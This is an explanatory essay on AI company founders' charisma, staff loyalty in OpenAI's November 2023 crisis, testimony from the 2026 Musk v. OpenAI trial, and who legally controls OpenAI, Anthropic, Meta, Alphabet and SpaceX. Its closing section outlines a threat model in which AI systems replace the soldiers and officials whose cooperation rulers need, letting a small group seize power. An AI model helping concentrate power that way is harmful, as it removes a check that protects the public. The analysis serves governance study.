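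Weber also thought charismatic authority was unstable because in its pure form it has no salaries, careers or fixed rules, and followers live on gifts or plunder. A few enthusiasts will put up with this, but most people want a family and a secure position. In *The Types of Authority and Imperative Co-ordination*, a chapter of the same work, Weber wrote that the great majority of disciples eventually "make their living" out of their calling. They therefore set up offices, regular incomes and tests for new members, a change Weber called routinisation. Swatos, in *Routinization*, stresses succession, because a group held together by devotion to one person can't survive losing that person unless it has an orderly way to choose a successor.

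### Mission, recognition and proof at the AI companies

In 2013, two years before he helped found OpenAI, Altman published a short blog post called *Successful people*. In it he repeated a now-famous line he had heard from the technology executive Qi Lu: "The most successful people create religions." Altman added that the most successful founders "are on a mission to create something closer to a religion" and at some point find that a company is the easiest way to do it. The post shows that he saw a sense of mission as a practical advantage, but it is poor evidence that he planned to turn AGI into a faith, because he was writing about start-ups in general. Innovate LI's *Sam Altman is, no surprise, focused and intense* reports similar advice from him, that building a company is "somewhat like building a religion".

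Few employers can offer a larger mission than OpenAI's, which is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. Karen Hao told Big Think that Altman often tells employees that OpenAI is an unusual company, and that he uses a "quasi-religious sense of purpose" to keep them aligned. She has followed some employees for years and says their beliefs changed dramatically after they joined, because everyone they spoke to each day shared the same conviction. If she is right, the companies hire some believers and turn other employees into believers. But Hao is a severe critic of OpenAI, and the people who agreed to talk to her may not be typical.

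Paul Graham saw Altman as exceptional before Altman had had a major success. Graham co-founded Y Combinator, an investment firm that trains start-up founders, and funded Altman's first company. In *Five Founders*, he wrote that Altman and Steve Jobs were the founders he referred to most when advising others, and that meeting Altman had taught him that "the doctrine of the elect applies to startups". In Calvinist theology, the elect are the people whom God has chosen to save, regardless of merit. Graham was partly joking, but he was describing something close to Weber's charisma, a quality that a few people have and nobody can acquire by training.

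AI founders can offer proof more often than most leaders because each new model gives them another chance. ChatGPT provided that proof for Altman in late 2022. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, did so for Demis Hassabis and won him a share of a Nobel Prize in 2024. A disappointing model doesn't seem to weaken loyalty much. Hao says that public doubts after GPT-5's release in the summer of 2025 made people at OpenAI more resistant to criticism. Weber might answer that one bad summer does not count as "for long", and that the followers were still benefiting because investors kept raising OpenAI's valuation.

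Weber's pure type fits these companies badly in other ways. They have managers, contracts and generous salaries, so whatever charisma their founders have is already becoming routine. Sundar Pichai runs Google mainly because Alphabet's board appointed him. Musk may be the best example of a founder who wanted to pass his power to his heirs, a solution to the succession problem that Weber called hereditary charisma. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports that Altman testified, in a spring 2026 trial over OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit company, that Musk had wanted control of OpenAI to pass to his children after his death. Altman was Musk's opponent in the lawsuit, so his claim needs some caution.

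### How Altman and Amodei write about the future

Founders can speak to staff in person, but most of the public knows them through interviews and essays. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) compares two essays from autumn 2024. Altman published "The Intelligence Age", about 1,000 words long, on 23 September. Amodei published "Machines of Loving Grace", about ten times as long, in October.

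Barkett treats both essays as attempts to establish a sociotechnical imaginary, like the one around the Stargate data-centre plan. Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim developed this concept to compare countries, for example in how the governments of the United States and South Korea presented nuclear power. They describe an imaginary as a vision that a whole group comes to share, including a view of how people ought to live. Once it is well established, people stop noticing its assumptions and begin to see one possible future as the only one.

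Barkett extends the idea from states to companies. Voters can't remove the chief executive of OpenAI or Anthropic the way they can remove a government whose plans for nuclear power they dislike. He finds four rhetorical operations in both essays.

Barkett calls the first move self-exemption, in which an author rejects the role of prophet and then takes it up. Amodei complains of AI leaders who talk as if they were "a prophet leading their people to salvation". He then predicts that AI could prevent or cure most diseases and double the human lifespan. Barkett doesn't accuse Amodei of bad faith, and thinks the head of an AI company can hardly write about the future in any other way.

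The second, teleological naturalization, makes AGI look like the natural next stage of history. Altman goes from the Stone Age to the Agricultural and Industrial Ages, then writes that "the path to the Intelligence Age is paved with compute, energy, and human will". The word "path" implies that the destination is already set, so the reader may forget that particular companies and investors are choosing it. Amodei says humanity "was already headed" toward democracy and the rule of law, and that AI could get it there sooner.

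The third is qualified acknowledgment, in which the author admits a risk and quickly moves past it. On jobs, Altman writes, "I have no fear that we'll run out of things to do", and points out that nobody today wishes to be a lamplighter. Amodei spends much longer on obstacles, listing five that could slow progress, including the speed of the physical world and a shortage of data. But he still predicts 50 to 100 years of biological progress in five to ten years.

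The fourth is implicit indispensability, in which the author makes his company seem necessary without promoting it. Neither man mentions competitors, revenue or investors. Amodei names Anthropic only twice and ends with "We have the opportunity to play some small role in making it real." His "we" could mean Anthropic or all of humanity.

Barkett's readings of the second and third operations are persuasive. The reading of the first is less convincing in Altman's case, because the main evidence is Altman's admission that AI "will not be an entirely positive story". Barkett also counts this acknowledgment of risk as the third operation, and Altman never disclaims the role of prophet. Barkett also gives little weight to a hedge in Amodei's essay, where the line about humanity's direction begins "If not inevitably, then at least as a statistical tendency". The fourth operation is hard to test.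 Amodei barely mentions Anthropic, which Barkett treats as a subtle kind of promotion, but if Amodei had praised the company at length, a critic would have called that advertising.

The study covers only two essays, and Barkett reports no second reader who might have classified the passages differently. He chose essays that both set out to describe a good future, so some resemblance was likely. He concedes that imitation or shared market pressure may explain part of the resemblance. The study includes no company with a different style for comparison, and Barkett suggests studying Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Amodei has since called publicly for slower AI development, which a study of his later writing would have to consider.

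Most importantly for the question of loyalty, Barkett has no evidence about how readers responded. He says so and describes the essays as attempts. Some signs suggest that the attempts have failed with much of the public. Two years after the essays, the Politico poll found that most Americans worried about AI destroying humanity. During the 2026 trial in Oakland, protesters who denounced both Musk and Altman regularly gathered outside the courthouse, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk*. However, protesters are not a representative sample of the public, and people can distrust a founder while using his product every day.

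Staff matter more to a founder's power than the public does. Weber noted that rulers who are secure enough can stop trying to seem legitimate to their subjects, but they still need some basis for their staff's obedience.

### Five days in November 2023

OpenAI's crisis is the best-known test of how far staff would go for a founder. At the time, a six-member non-profit board controlled the company and had full legal power to dismiss Altman. Its members were Altman, his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, and three independent directors, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner.

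On Friday 17 November, the board dismissed Altman. The only reason OpenAI (2023) gave in its announcement was that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which had made it harder for the directors to do their job. It gave no example. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. The board also removed Brockman as chairman but said he would stay on as president. Hours later, Brockman told employees "I quit" (Fortune, 2023). By the evening three more people had left, including the director of research, Jakub Pachocki, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023).

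On Saturday 18 November, investors and executives pressed the board to reverse Altman's dismissal. OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, told staff that the dismissal was due to a breakdown in communication, not to malfeasance or the company's financial or safety practices. Employees still had not been told what Altman had done.

On **Sunday 19 November**, Altman came to the office to negotiate, but the talks failed. The board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch. Late that night Satya Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team at Microsoft. He also publicly offered to hire any OpenAI staff who left, according to Eastern Eye's *Mira Murati claims Sam Altman fostered rivalry among OpenAI executives*.

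On Monday 20 November, employees published a letter threatening to join Altman at Microsoft unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. More than 500 had signed by the morning, and over 700 of roughly 770 employees had signed by the end of the day. Murati and Sutskever both signed. Sutskever had voted to dismiss Altman three days earlier and now said he regretted it.

Late on Tuesday 21 November, OpenAI announced an agreement for Altman to return as chief executive, with a new board. Toner and McCauley left the board, and D'Angelo stayed. Altman did not get his board seat back until March 2024.

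Shear had been chief executive for about two days and had all the legal authority of the office, but almost nobody would follow him. The staff had several reasons to sign other than charisma, though Weber might have seen this as a clear case of charisma defeating legal authority.

### Why the staff signed

Money was one reason for OpenAI's employees to support Altman. They were about to sell some of their shares to investors led by Thrive Capital, in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion, up from about $29 billion earlier that year. Ignoring dilution, a stake worth $1 million at the earlier price would have been worth nearly $3 million at the new one. A mass resignation would probably have ended the sale, and Altman's absence alone might have done so too.

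This explains why employees reacted so strongly better than it explains why they backed Altman, since an employee who cared only about the sale would have backed anyone who could save it. That person was probably Altman, because investors wanted him back. Microsoft also said it would match the pay of anyone who moved, so employees had less to lose by threatening to leave, although it isn't clear that the offer would have covered the full value of their OpenAI shares. OpenAI could help settle how much money mattered by showing whether employees with little equity were slower to sign.

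Fear that the company would collapse is the best-documented motive, because Murati later testified to it. She said that "OpenAI was at catastrophic risk of falling apart", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). She feared that researchers would leave for Google DeepMind or xAI. Antena 3's *Dezvăluiri din interiorul OpenAI în procesul lui Elon Musk cu Sam Altman*, a Romanian report based on Forbes, adds that rallying staff around OpenAI's biggest partners was a key part of her plan to hold the company together. Her support for Altman's return is hard to describe as devotion, because she thought he had deceived her.

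The board's silence probably made a difference too. The directors asked employees to accept a decision that would cost them a great deal, and explained it in one vague sentence. Murati pressed them for a fuller justification. Financial Express' *‘My concern with Sam was…’* reports her view that the directors had not followed a trustworthy process. Some employees might have hesitated to sign if they had known in 2023 what the directors would say in court in 2026. But Murati and Sutskever already knew much of it and signed anyway, so a fuller explanation might not have changed the outcome.

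Staff also had to guess what their colleagues would do. Suppose 70 of the 770 would have followed Altman to any company, and the other 700 had no strong feelings about him but wanted to work wherever most of the good researchers were. Once the 70 had signed, others would have begun to think that most of the staff might leave, and each further signature would have made staying look worse. So 90% of the staff could have signed the letter even if only 9% were devoted to Altman. Refusing to sign was also awkward, since anyone who refused might soon be working for him again.

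This example is hypothetical, and the true number of devotees could have been much higher. People asked for Altman by name, and many offered to follow him to a giant corporation they had not chosen to work for. But nobody had to carry out the threat in the letter. Weber warned that people may fake loyalty out of self-interest, and a signature doesn't show who was doing so.

### What the directors and Murati said under oath

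The public heard the board's reasons in detail in spring 2026, when the trial court in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI played recorded testimony from Toner, McCauley and Murati.

Toner said that the board's decision to remove Altman began when Sutskever confided his own concerns to her. She said the directors acted on "a pattern of behavior" rather than a single cause, and that the pattern involved Altman's honesty, candour and resistance to board oversight (Fortune, 2026). The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that McCauley was "cautiously optimistic" about OpenAI when she joined the board in 2018. She too had come to doubt Altman's truthfulness. *OpenAI CEO Altman Fueled 'Toxic Culture Of Lying,' Jury Told* (Atkins, 2026) reports that a director who voted to remove him said his deceptions had fostered a "toxic culture of lying". Shivon Zilis, a former director who now works for Musk's company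 Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children, recalled the board's "extreme concern" that OpenAI had released ChatGPT without telling the board.

Murati complained of "Sam saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person". She said that Altman had set executives against one another and undermined her in her job. Her most specific allegation was that he had falsely told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board, according to *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). She also testified that he kept managing the same way after he returned.

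According to California Insider, Altman said, "I was not trying to deceive the board," and added that he felt bad about the misunderstandings. He said he had come back because he cared about the mission and the people. Steven Molo, Musk's lawyer, pressed him on his conditions for returning, which included removing the old board and vetting a new one with Nadella's approval.

Molo opened his cross-examination by asking Altman whether he was completely trustworthy. Altman answered "I believe so," according to Bloomberg Law's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. When Molo pressed him on that wording, Altman changed his answer to yes. Molo then listed Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley as people who had testified that Altman had lied to or misled them. Altman said he was not aware of their testimony but did not agree with it.

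Molo also raised Altman's 2023 testimony to a Senate committee, in which Altman said he had no equity in OpenAI but did not mention an indirect interest. Weber thought that purely charismatic leaders scorn using their gifts to earn a regular income. A chief executive with no shares in his company comes close to that ideal, so it matters whether Altman's statement was complete.

Four people who worked closely with Altman gave broadly similar accounts, which is fairly strong evidence that he was not always candid with them. But Musk's lawyers chose which testimony to use against Altman, and Murati now runs a competing company. In March 2024 a law firm hired by the new board concluded that trust had broken down but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. OpenAI has never published the full report. The jury did not settle the matter either, because it found that Musk had sued too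 late.

### The person, the mission or the equity

By signing the November 2023 letter in support of Altman, OpenAI employees could serve him, the mission as they saw it and their own finances all at once. Cases in which a founder left when staff had less money at stake are more useful for separating these motives.

| Founder's departure | What other staff did | Money at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Steve Jobs from Apple, 1985 | Five employees joined his new company | They left a large listed company for a start-up |
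| Musk from OpenAI, 2018 | No mass departure | OpenAI was still a non-profit, and staff had no shares |
| Altman from OpenAI, 2023 | Over 700 threatened to leave | A share sale at a valuation of about $86 billion |

Jobs was at least as famous for his personal magnetism as Altman, and Apple had thousands of employees. But no large company offered to hire them all, and Jobs had lost most of his duties months before he left. Musk was well known when he left OpenAI in 2018 after failing to win control. He had provided much of its early money but did not run it from day to day. Bloomberg Law's *Musk, Altman Management Styles Under Fire at OpenAI Trial* (2026) reports that witnesses said he had a hot temper and lacked the technical competence to oversee AI development, so he may never have had the staff's recognition. The two cases suggest that a famous founder's departure isn't enough to cause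 a revolt like the one in 2023, though they don't show that money caused it.

Some of Altman's senior staff have left him, too. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI but kept the goal of building advanced AI, and they usually cite disagreement about how to develop it safely as their reason for leaving. Sutskever and Murati left in 2024 and founded their own companies, and Murati took many OpenAI employees with her. People with enough standing to attract investors can apparently switch loyalties quite easily.

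Others distinguish the mission from the company's business. A former employee named Campbell testified in 2026 that OpenAI needed vast computing power for its commercial products, but that this was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". Altman's supporters believe that only a company with enormous revenue can afford to build AGI. Both sides can claim loyalty to the mission because its promise to benefit all of humanity is vague enough to justify either course.

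Weber wrote that disciples have both ideal and material interests in keeping a movement going, and that the material ones grow as the movement settles into routine. At OpenAI, much of the material interest comes from shares, which give employees a reason to stay even if they stop believing in Altman. Leaving on principle was probably a better sign of belief in the mission in 2021, when nobody knew what Anthropic would be worth. Today, a well-known researcher who resigns from a frontier company can expect investors to offer money for a new one.

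## Who holds legal control of the leading companies

OpenAI's board had the legal right to dismiss Sam Altman in 2023, but the company's staff forced his return. Altman depended on their support because he had no controlling block of shares. Mark Zuckerberg has most of the votes at Meta, so he doesn't need his employees' loyalty to keep his job.

In an ordinary American company, shareholders elect the directors, and the directors hire and dismiss the chief executive. Changing the charter, the company's basic legal document, usually requires approval from both shareholders and directors. Legal control therefore depends on who appoints the directors, who can dismiss the chief executive and who can change those rules. At the frontier companies, ordinary shareholders rarely hold these powers.

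### How 13% of the shares can carry 60% of the votes

Companies with dual-class shares attach more votes to some shares than to others. Typically the founders' shares carry ten votes each and the public's carry one. If a founder holds a fraction *f* of the equity, all of it in ten-vote shares, and everyone else holds one-vote shares, then:

founder's share of the votes = 10*f* / (10*f* + 1 − *f*)

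If a founder's shares carry ten votes each and all other shares carry one, a founder who owns a fraction *f* of the equity has 10*f* / (10*f* + 1 − *f*) of the votes. A founder with 13% of the equity therefore has 1.3 / (1.3 + 0.87), or about 60% of the votes. The founder has a majority when 10*f* exceeds 1 − *f*, which means owning more than one-eleventh of the equity, or about 9.1%. A founder who starts with a large stake can therefore sell most of it and still keep a majority of the votes.

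| Holders | Share of equity | Votes by the formula | Actual votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zuckerberg at Meta, 2025 | About 13% | 60% | About 61% |
| Larry Page and Sergey Brin at Alphabet, 2025 | About 6% | 39% | About 52% |
| Musk at SpaceX, before the merger with xAI | About 42% | 88% | About 79% |
| Anthropic's seven founders, November 2026 | About 10% | 53% | 50.1% from one special share, plus their ordinary shares |

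The formula is almost exact for Zuckerberg. Its result is too low for Google's founders, Page and Brin, because about 45% of Alphabet's shares have no votes. Leaving those shares out of the denominator raises the result to 55%, which is slightly too high because other people also own some ten-vote shares. Musk also had fewer votes than the formula predicts, presumably for the same reason.

### Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX

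Meta's shareholders elect all its directors every year, so in practice Zuckerberg chooses them. The board could legally dismiss him, but he could then replace the board. He can also block any change to the charter. Outside shareholders have repeatedly backed proposals to give every share one vote, but his votes have defeated them.

The courts are the main place where shareholders can still contest Zuckerberg's control. In 2016 Meta, then called Facebook, planned to issue non-voting shares so that he could give away most of his stock and keep control. Shareholders sued, and the company dropped the plan in 2017, shortly before he was due to testify. The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) reports that a new suit in Delaware's Court of Chancery challenges another change to Meta's shares meant to preserve his control.

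Alphabet has a similar legal structure, but its controlling shareholders don't run the company. Page and Brin gave up their executive jobs in 2019 and stayed on the board. If they vote together, they can choose the directors, who can dismiss Sundar Pichai. Neither has a majority alone, so other shareholders would decide any vote where the two disagreed. The scientists who lead Google DeepMind have no comparable power. Demis Hassabis never had enough votes to control Alphabet in the 16 years he spent building the laboratory.

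Musk is both chief executive and controlling shareholder of SpaceX, so he can choose the directors who have the power to dismiss him. The company's June 2026 listing barely affected his control. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), SpaceX raised $75 billion at a valuation of about $1.77 trillion, so it sold only around 4% of the company to new investors. The earlier merger with xAI also brought in xAI's shareholders, but Musk was the largest of them.

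xAI began as a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns, but it had given up that status by 2024. As part of SpaceX it now has the same board as the rockets. SpaceX is incorporated in Texas, where a 2025 law lets listed companies stop shareholders from suing on the company's behalf unless they own up to 3% of the shares. If SpaceX used that option in full, a shareholder would have needed about $53 billion of stock at the offer price to bring such a case.

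### The 2017 fight over OpenAI

Musk once sought similar control over OpenAI. By the summer of 2017, its founders had concluded that a non-profit could not raise enough money for the computing power they needed, and were discussing creating a for-profit company. Emails disclosed in Musk's later lawsuit, and others that OpenAI published in its defence, record the negotiations. Musk wanted to own a majority of the equity, be chief executive and control the board at the start. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control" but expected this to change quickly as the board grew.

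On 20 September, Ilya Sutskever wrote to Musk and Altman on behalf of himself and Greg Brockman. He told Musk that the proposed structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk had said he didn't want such control, but Sutskever thought the negotiations had shown how much it mattered to him. The founders had set up OpenAI partly because they feared that Hassabis might create an "AGI dictatorship", and Sutskever argued that it made no sense to build a structure in which Musk could become a dictator. He also asked Altman why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him, and whether AGI was really his main motivation.

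Musk replied that he had had enough. He told them either to leave and start their own venture or to keep OpenAI as a non-profit, and said he would stop funding it until they committed to staying. Early in 2018 he backed a plan to attach OpenAI to his car company, Tesla, which could pay for the research. The others refused, and he left the board that February. OpenAI said publicly that he left because Tesla's AI work might create a conflict of interest. International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) dates both his bid for majority control and the Tesla plan to early 2018, but the emails show that the argument over control began in 2017.

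The emails are good evidence because the founders wrote them before anyone expected a trial. They don't show what Musk would have done with his control, and he may have meant what he said about giving it up. Sutskever objected to a structure in which everyone else would have to rely on Musk's intentions, whatever they were.

### *Musk v. OpenAI*

OpenAI created a for-profit arm in 2019, controlled by its non-profit. Musk sued in 2024, alleging that Altman and Brockman "stole a charity" by using his early support, worth $38 million, to build a business that would make them rich. He claimed breach of charitable trust (using charitable assets for something other than their purpose) and unjust enrichment, and he accused Microsoft of helping.

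Musk wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman and to undo the restructuring that OpenAI completed in 2025. If he had won everything, a judge would have decided who ran OpenAI. The Los Angeles Times' *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit, sides with OpenAI in bitter feud* says he sought more than $100 billion in damages, payable to OpenAI's non-profit rather than to himself, while The Free Press Journal reports $150 billion. OpenAI said he was trying to weaken a competitor of xAI.

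The trial began in Oakland on 27 April 2026. On 18 May, after deliberating for less than two hours, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it the same day and dismissed his claims.

The law allowed three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. Because Musk sued in August 2024, any harm had to fall after August 2021 for the first claim and after August 2022 for the second. The cut-off for the claim against Microsoft was November 2021. Musk said he realized only in 2023 how far OpenAI had moved from its origins. OpenAI replied that someone so closely involved in its early work should have known much sooner, and the jury agreed.

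The jury did not decide the main dispute, which was whether the founders' promises had created a charitable trust that a donor could enforce, and whether Altman and Brockman had broken it. Dan Ives, an analyst at Wedbush Securities, told The Free Press Journal that the verdict ruled out the worst case, which is true for investors but does little to show whether OpenAI kept its promises.

Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, because the decision gave people "a free license to loot charities" if they kept quiet for a few years, the Los Angeles Times reported. The dismissal of his claims stands unless that court reverses it. A separate case had reached the same court by July. In that case, xAI accuses OpenAI of stealing trade secrets about data centres by hiring xAI's staff, and a lower court had dismissed the suit twice, International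 Business Times reports.

### OpenAI and its foundation

No founder holds a majority of the votes at OpenAI. *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in the October 2025 restructuring, the business became a public benefit corporation and the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of its equity. Under an agreement with California's attorney general, the foundation can appoint and remove every director of the business, which gives it far more power over the board than its stake alone would.

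The company's directors can dismiss Altman. If they refused, the foundation could replace them with people who would. But many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, and Altman sits on both of the boards that are supposed to oversee him. The foundation has no shareholders, so its directors choose their own successors.

The agreement gives the foundation's Safety and Security Committee the unusual power to halt a model's release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. Normally, an internal group assesses the risks and makes recommendations, and Altman or someone he designates decides whether the model is safe enough to release. So the committee has to intervene against a decision management has made or is about to make.

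OpenAI has tried to keep some directors slightly removed from the company. Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, sits only on the foundation's board. So does Paul Christiano, who joined in September 2026 and attends the company's board meetings without a vote. Ellen Aprill, an expert on non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that the settlement protects the mission better than earlier proposals, which would have left the non-profit mainly handing out grants. She still worries that directors who serve on both boards will find it hard "not to be dazzled by the potential for profits", and notes that outsiders see little of how the company is run.

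The 2025 agreement may not be permanent. OpenAI was planning a stock market listing in mid-2026, but under the present rules people who bought its shares would not choose its directors. In June an expert told Fortune (2026) that if this made it hard to list at a reasonable valuation, he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to change the agreement. The change would need their consent.

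### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic went public with two separate sources of control. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed for investors, calls its structure "novel". It has five classes of common stock:

| Class | Holders | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share |
| N | Mainly business partners | None, except where the law requires |
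| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% on general matters, including the other directors |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters |

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a body of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic, and its job is to keep the company to its public purpose. It is meant to have five members, who serve one-year terms and elect their successors. The trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors through its single Class T share.

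Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, also compares the arrangement with that of The New York Times. The Ochs-Sulzberger family controls the newspaper's parent company through shares that elect about 70% of its board. Unlike the family, Anthropic's trustees own no stake in the company, so they have no fortune to protect but also face no personal loss if they choose badly.

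NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the trust cannot dismiss Dario Amodei directly and has to act through the directors it elects. Assuming a simple majority is enough, dismissing him takes four of the board's seven votes. The trust elects four directors, Amodei and his sister Daniela hold two seats, and the founders' votes decide the remaining seat. The trust's four directors would therefore probably all have to agree, though the trustees could replace any who refused.

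That majority was not in effect in early October. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a LessWrong post, pointed out that one of the trust's four seats had been vacant since a director resigned in May. The trust's three remaining directors could not have outvoted the other three, and the chief executive would have broken a tie on most matters.

Anthropic's first confidential draft left control with the trust and gave the founders no special share, according to The Legal 500. A later draft added the share. The founders had divided their holdings almost equally, so each had only a modest stake. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* says that even their combined influence would have been limited once the company had public shareholders.

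Ten-vote shares would have given Anthropic's founders about 53% of the votes at first, but they would have lost their majority once new shares reduced their stake below 9.1%. The Class F share keeps 50.1% of the votes however many shares Anthropic sells. The founders also hold ordinary shares, which carried about a quarter of the ordinary votes before the listing. If that is still roughly true, the founders could together cast around 60% of all votes, about the same as Zuckerberg at Meta.

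However, no single founder has his power. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, each of the seven has one vote on how to use the Class F share, so Amodei needs three others to vote with him. If the founders can't reach a majority, the share's votes generally follow those of the Class A shareholders, which leaves the decision to the public.

It is less clear who could abolish or weaken the trust. When Anthropic introduced the trust in 2023, it said that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent, a provision Fortune later called a "kill switch". But loops found no such provision in the charter in force before the listing, which allowed the Class T share to be converted only with the trust's consent. He concluded that the provision must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

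*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the company's registration statement by a commentator who writes often about AI risk, concludes that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees support them. On this reading, the trust looks like weak protection against a founder whom the employees admire, given the revolt at OpenAI.

The founders' share has no expiry date, but it ends once most of them have left. The trust would then have the most power in the company. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) reports that the board would at that point split into three groups serving three-year terms. This slows a hostile takeover because a buyer can't replace all the directors at once. Such boards have become less common at large American companies because they also make directors less answerable to shareholders.

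The founders also have influence in other ways. Kevin Frazier, a law professor in Texas, told Stokel-Walker that they had helped select the first trustees, and called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Nasdaq exempts majority-controlled companies from some of its usual rules, and Anthropic has used the exemption to put co-founder Daniela Amodei on its nominating and governance committee.

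*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the trust also has no authority over daily management or strategy. Two directors, the drug company executive Vas Narasimhan and the former White House official Chris Liddell, form the board's safety and risk committee. Frazier had seen no explicit rule requiring management to leave decisions about releasing a dangerous model to the board. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than for AI safety. Its appointees' backgrounds fit that description, though experience running large organisations may help them if they ever have to refuse a chief executive.

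Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, a legal form that protects the public less than its name suggests. Directors must balance shareholders' returns, the interests of people affected by the company and the company's stated purpose. But under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue them for failing to do so. At a listed company, those shareholders must hold at least 2% of the shares or $2 million of stock, whichever is less. Someone harmed by an AI system would have to rely on other laws.

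### What founder control protects

The usual defence of founder control is that it protects a company from impatient shareholders. Suppose a laboratory finds a worrying behaviour in a finished model and wants six months to investigate. The delay would immediately cost investors revenue, while most of the benefit would go to people who own no shares. A fund manager who has to show results this year might well vote for directors who would release the model, but a founder with a majority of the votes could outvote the other shareholders and delay the release.

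Anthropic warns investors that it may delay or abandon profitable opportunities for the sake of its public purpose. It also says its founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Investors chose to buy the shares and could read the terms first. The share price rose by more than a third on the first day of trading, the Hindustan Times reported, so the lack of votes doesn't seem to have deterred buyers.

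A founder whom no shareholder can remove may still hurry for fear of losing to competitors. Amodei promised on listing day to take as long as safety required, but Mowshowitz reads the registration statement as playing down how much Anthropic would sacrifice for safety, making slower development conditional on the rest of the industry, and claiming that the business will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement. The two positions are compatible if Amodei meant only that Anthropic would finish its own checks.

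Founders can use the same freedom to take larger risks. Ordinary shareholders might have stopped Zuckerberg's huge investment in superintelligence, or at least made him explain it more fully. Voting control lets a founder ignore pressure to take more risk or less, so its effect on safety depends on what the founder wants.

The legal scholars Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel made the standard case against permanent founder control in *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock* (2017). A founder's special insight may be worth a lot when a company lists, but it tends to fade as the founder ages and the industry changes. Founders also often sell shares, so they bear less of the cost of their mistakes. A founder with 13% of the equity loses 13 cents of every dollar the company wastes. Bebchuk and Kastiel proposed that founders' extra votes should expire after a fixed period unless the other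 shareholders renew them.

Expiry would suit a company whose main risk is losing money. It is less clearly an improvement if the risk is an unsafe AI system, because it would transfer power to shareholders who mostly want growth. Critics who worry about safety have more reason to want somebody outside both groups who can block decisions, which is the role the trust and the foundation are supposed to fill. But each depends on a few people to confront a successful chief executive, possibly against the wishes of the staff, as OpenAI's directors did in 2023.

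The formal answers for each company in late 2026 were as follows:

| Company | Who appoints the directors | Who can dismiss the chief executive | Who can change the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The foundation appoints all of them | The company's board, which the foundation can replace | The foundation and the company, within their agreement with the attorneys general |
| Anthropic | The trust elects four of seven; the founders' votes decide the other three | The board, where the trust's four directors are a majority | No single group; founders and employees together can overrule the trust, on Mowshowitz's reading |
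| Meta | Zuckerberg | The board, which Zuckerberg can replace | Zuckerberg, subject to lawsuits by other shareholders |
| Alphabet | Page and Brin, if they agree | The board, which Page and Brin can replace | Page and Brin, if they agree |
| SpaceX, including the former xAI | Musk | The board, which Musk can replace | Musk |

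## How AI could let a small group seize power

Voting control lets a founder such as Meta's Mark Zuckerberg replace the company's directors, but it doesn't give him command of the police. Ruling a country requires the cooperation of many soldiers, officials and workers, all of whom can refuse. Some researchers think AI could change this, because a ruler whose machines did those people's jobs would no longer need their cooperation.

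### Why rulers need helpers

Even a military coup needs some cooperation that its leader can't force. In episode 46 of the AI safety podcast AXRP, the researcher Tom Davidson explained this with an argument from Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Few soldiers want to fight their own comrades, so most of them back whoever they expect to win. A small part of an army can take over if the rest believe it has already won. In established democracies this works against plotters, because soldiers expect one another to stay loyal to the constitution. Plotters who succeed still need support afterwards. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that gave up power because so much of society was dissatisfied with its rule.

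Selectorate theory, from political science, describes a ruler's dependence on others using the sizes of two groups. *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002) defines the selectorate, *S*, as everyone with a say in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition, *W*, as the smallest group whose support keeps the leader in office. In a democracy, the selectorate is the electorate. In a one-party state, the selectorate might be the party's members, and the winning coalition might be a few powerful people among them.

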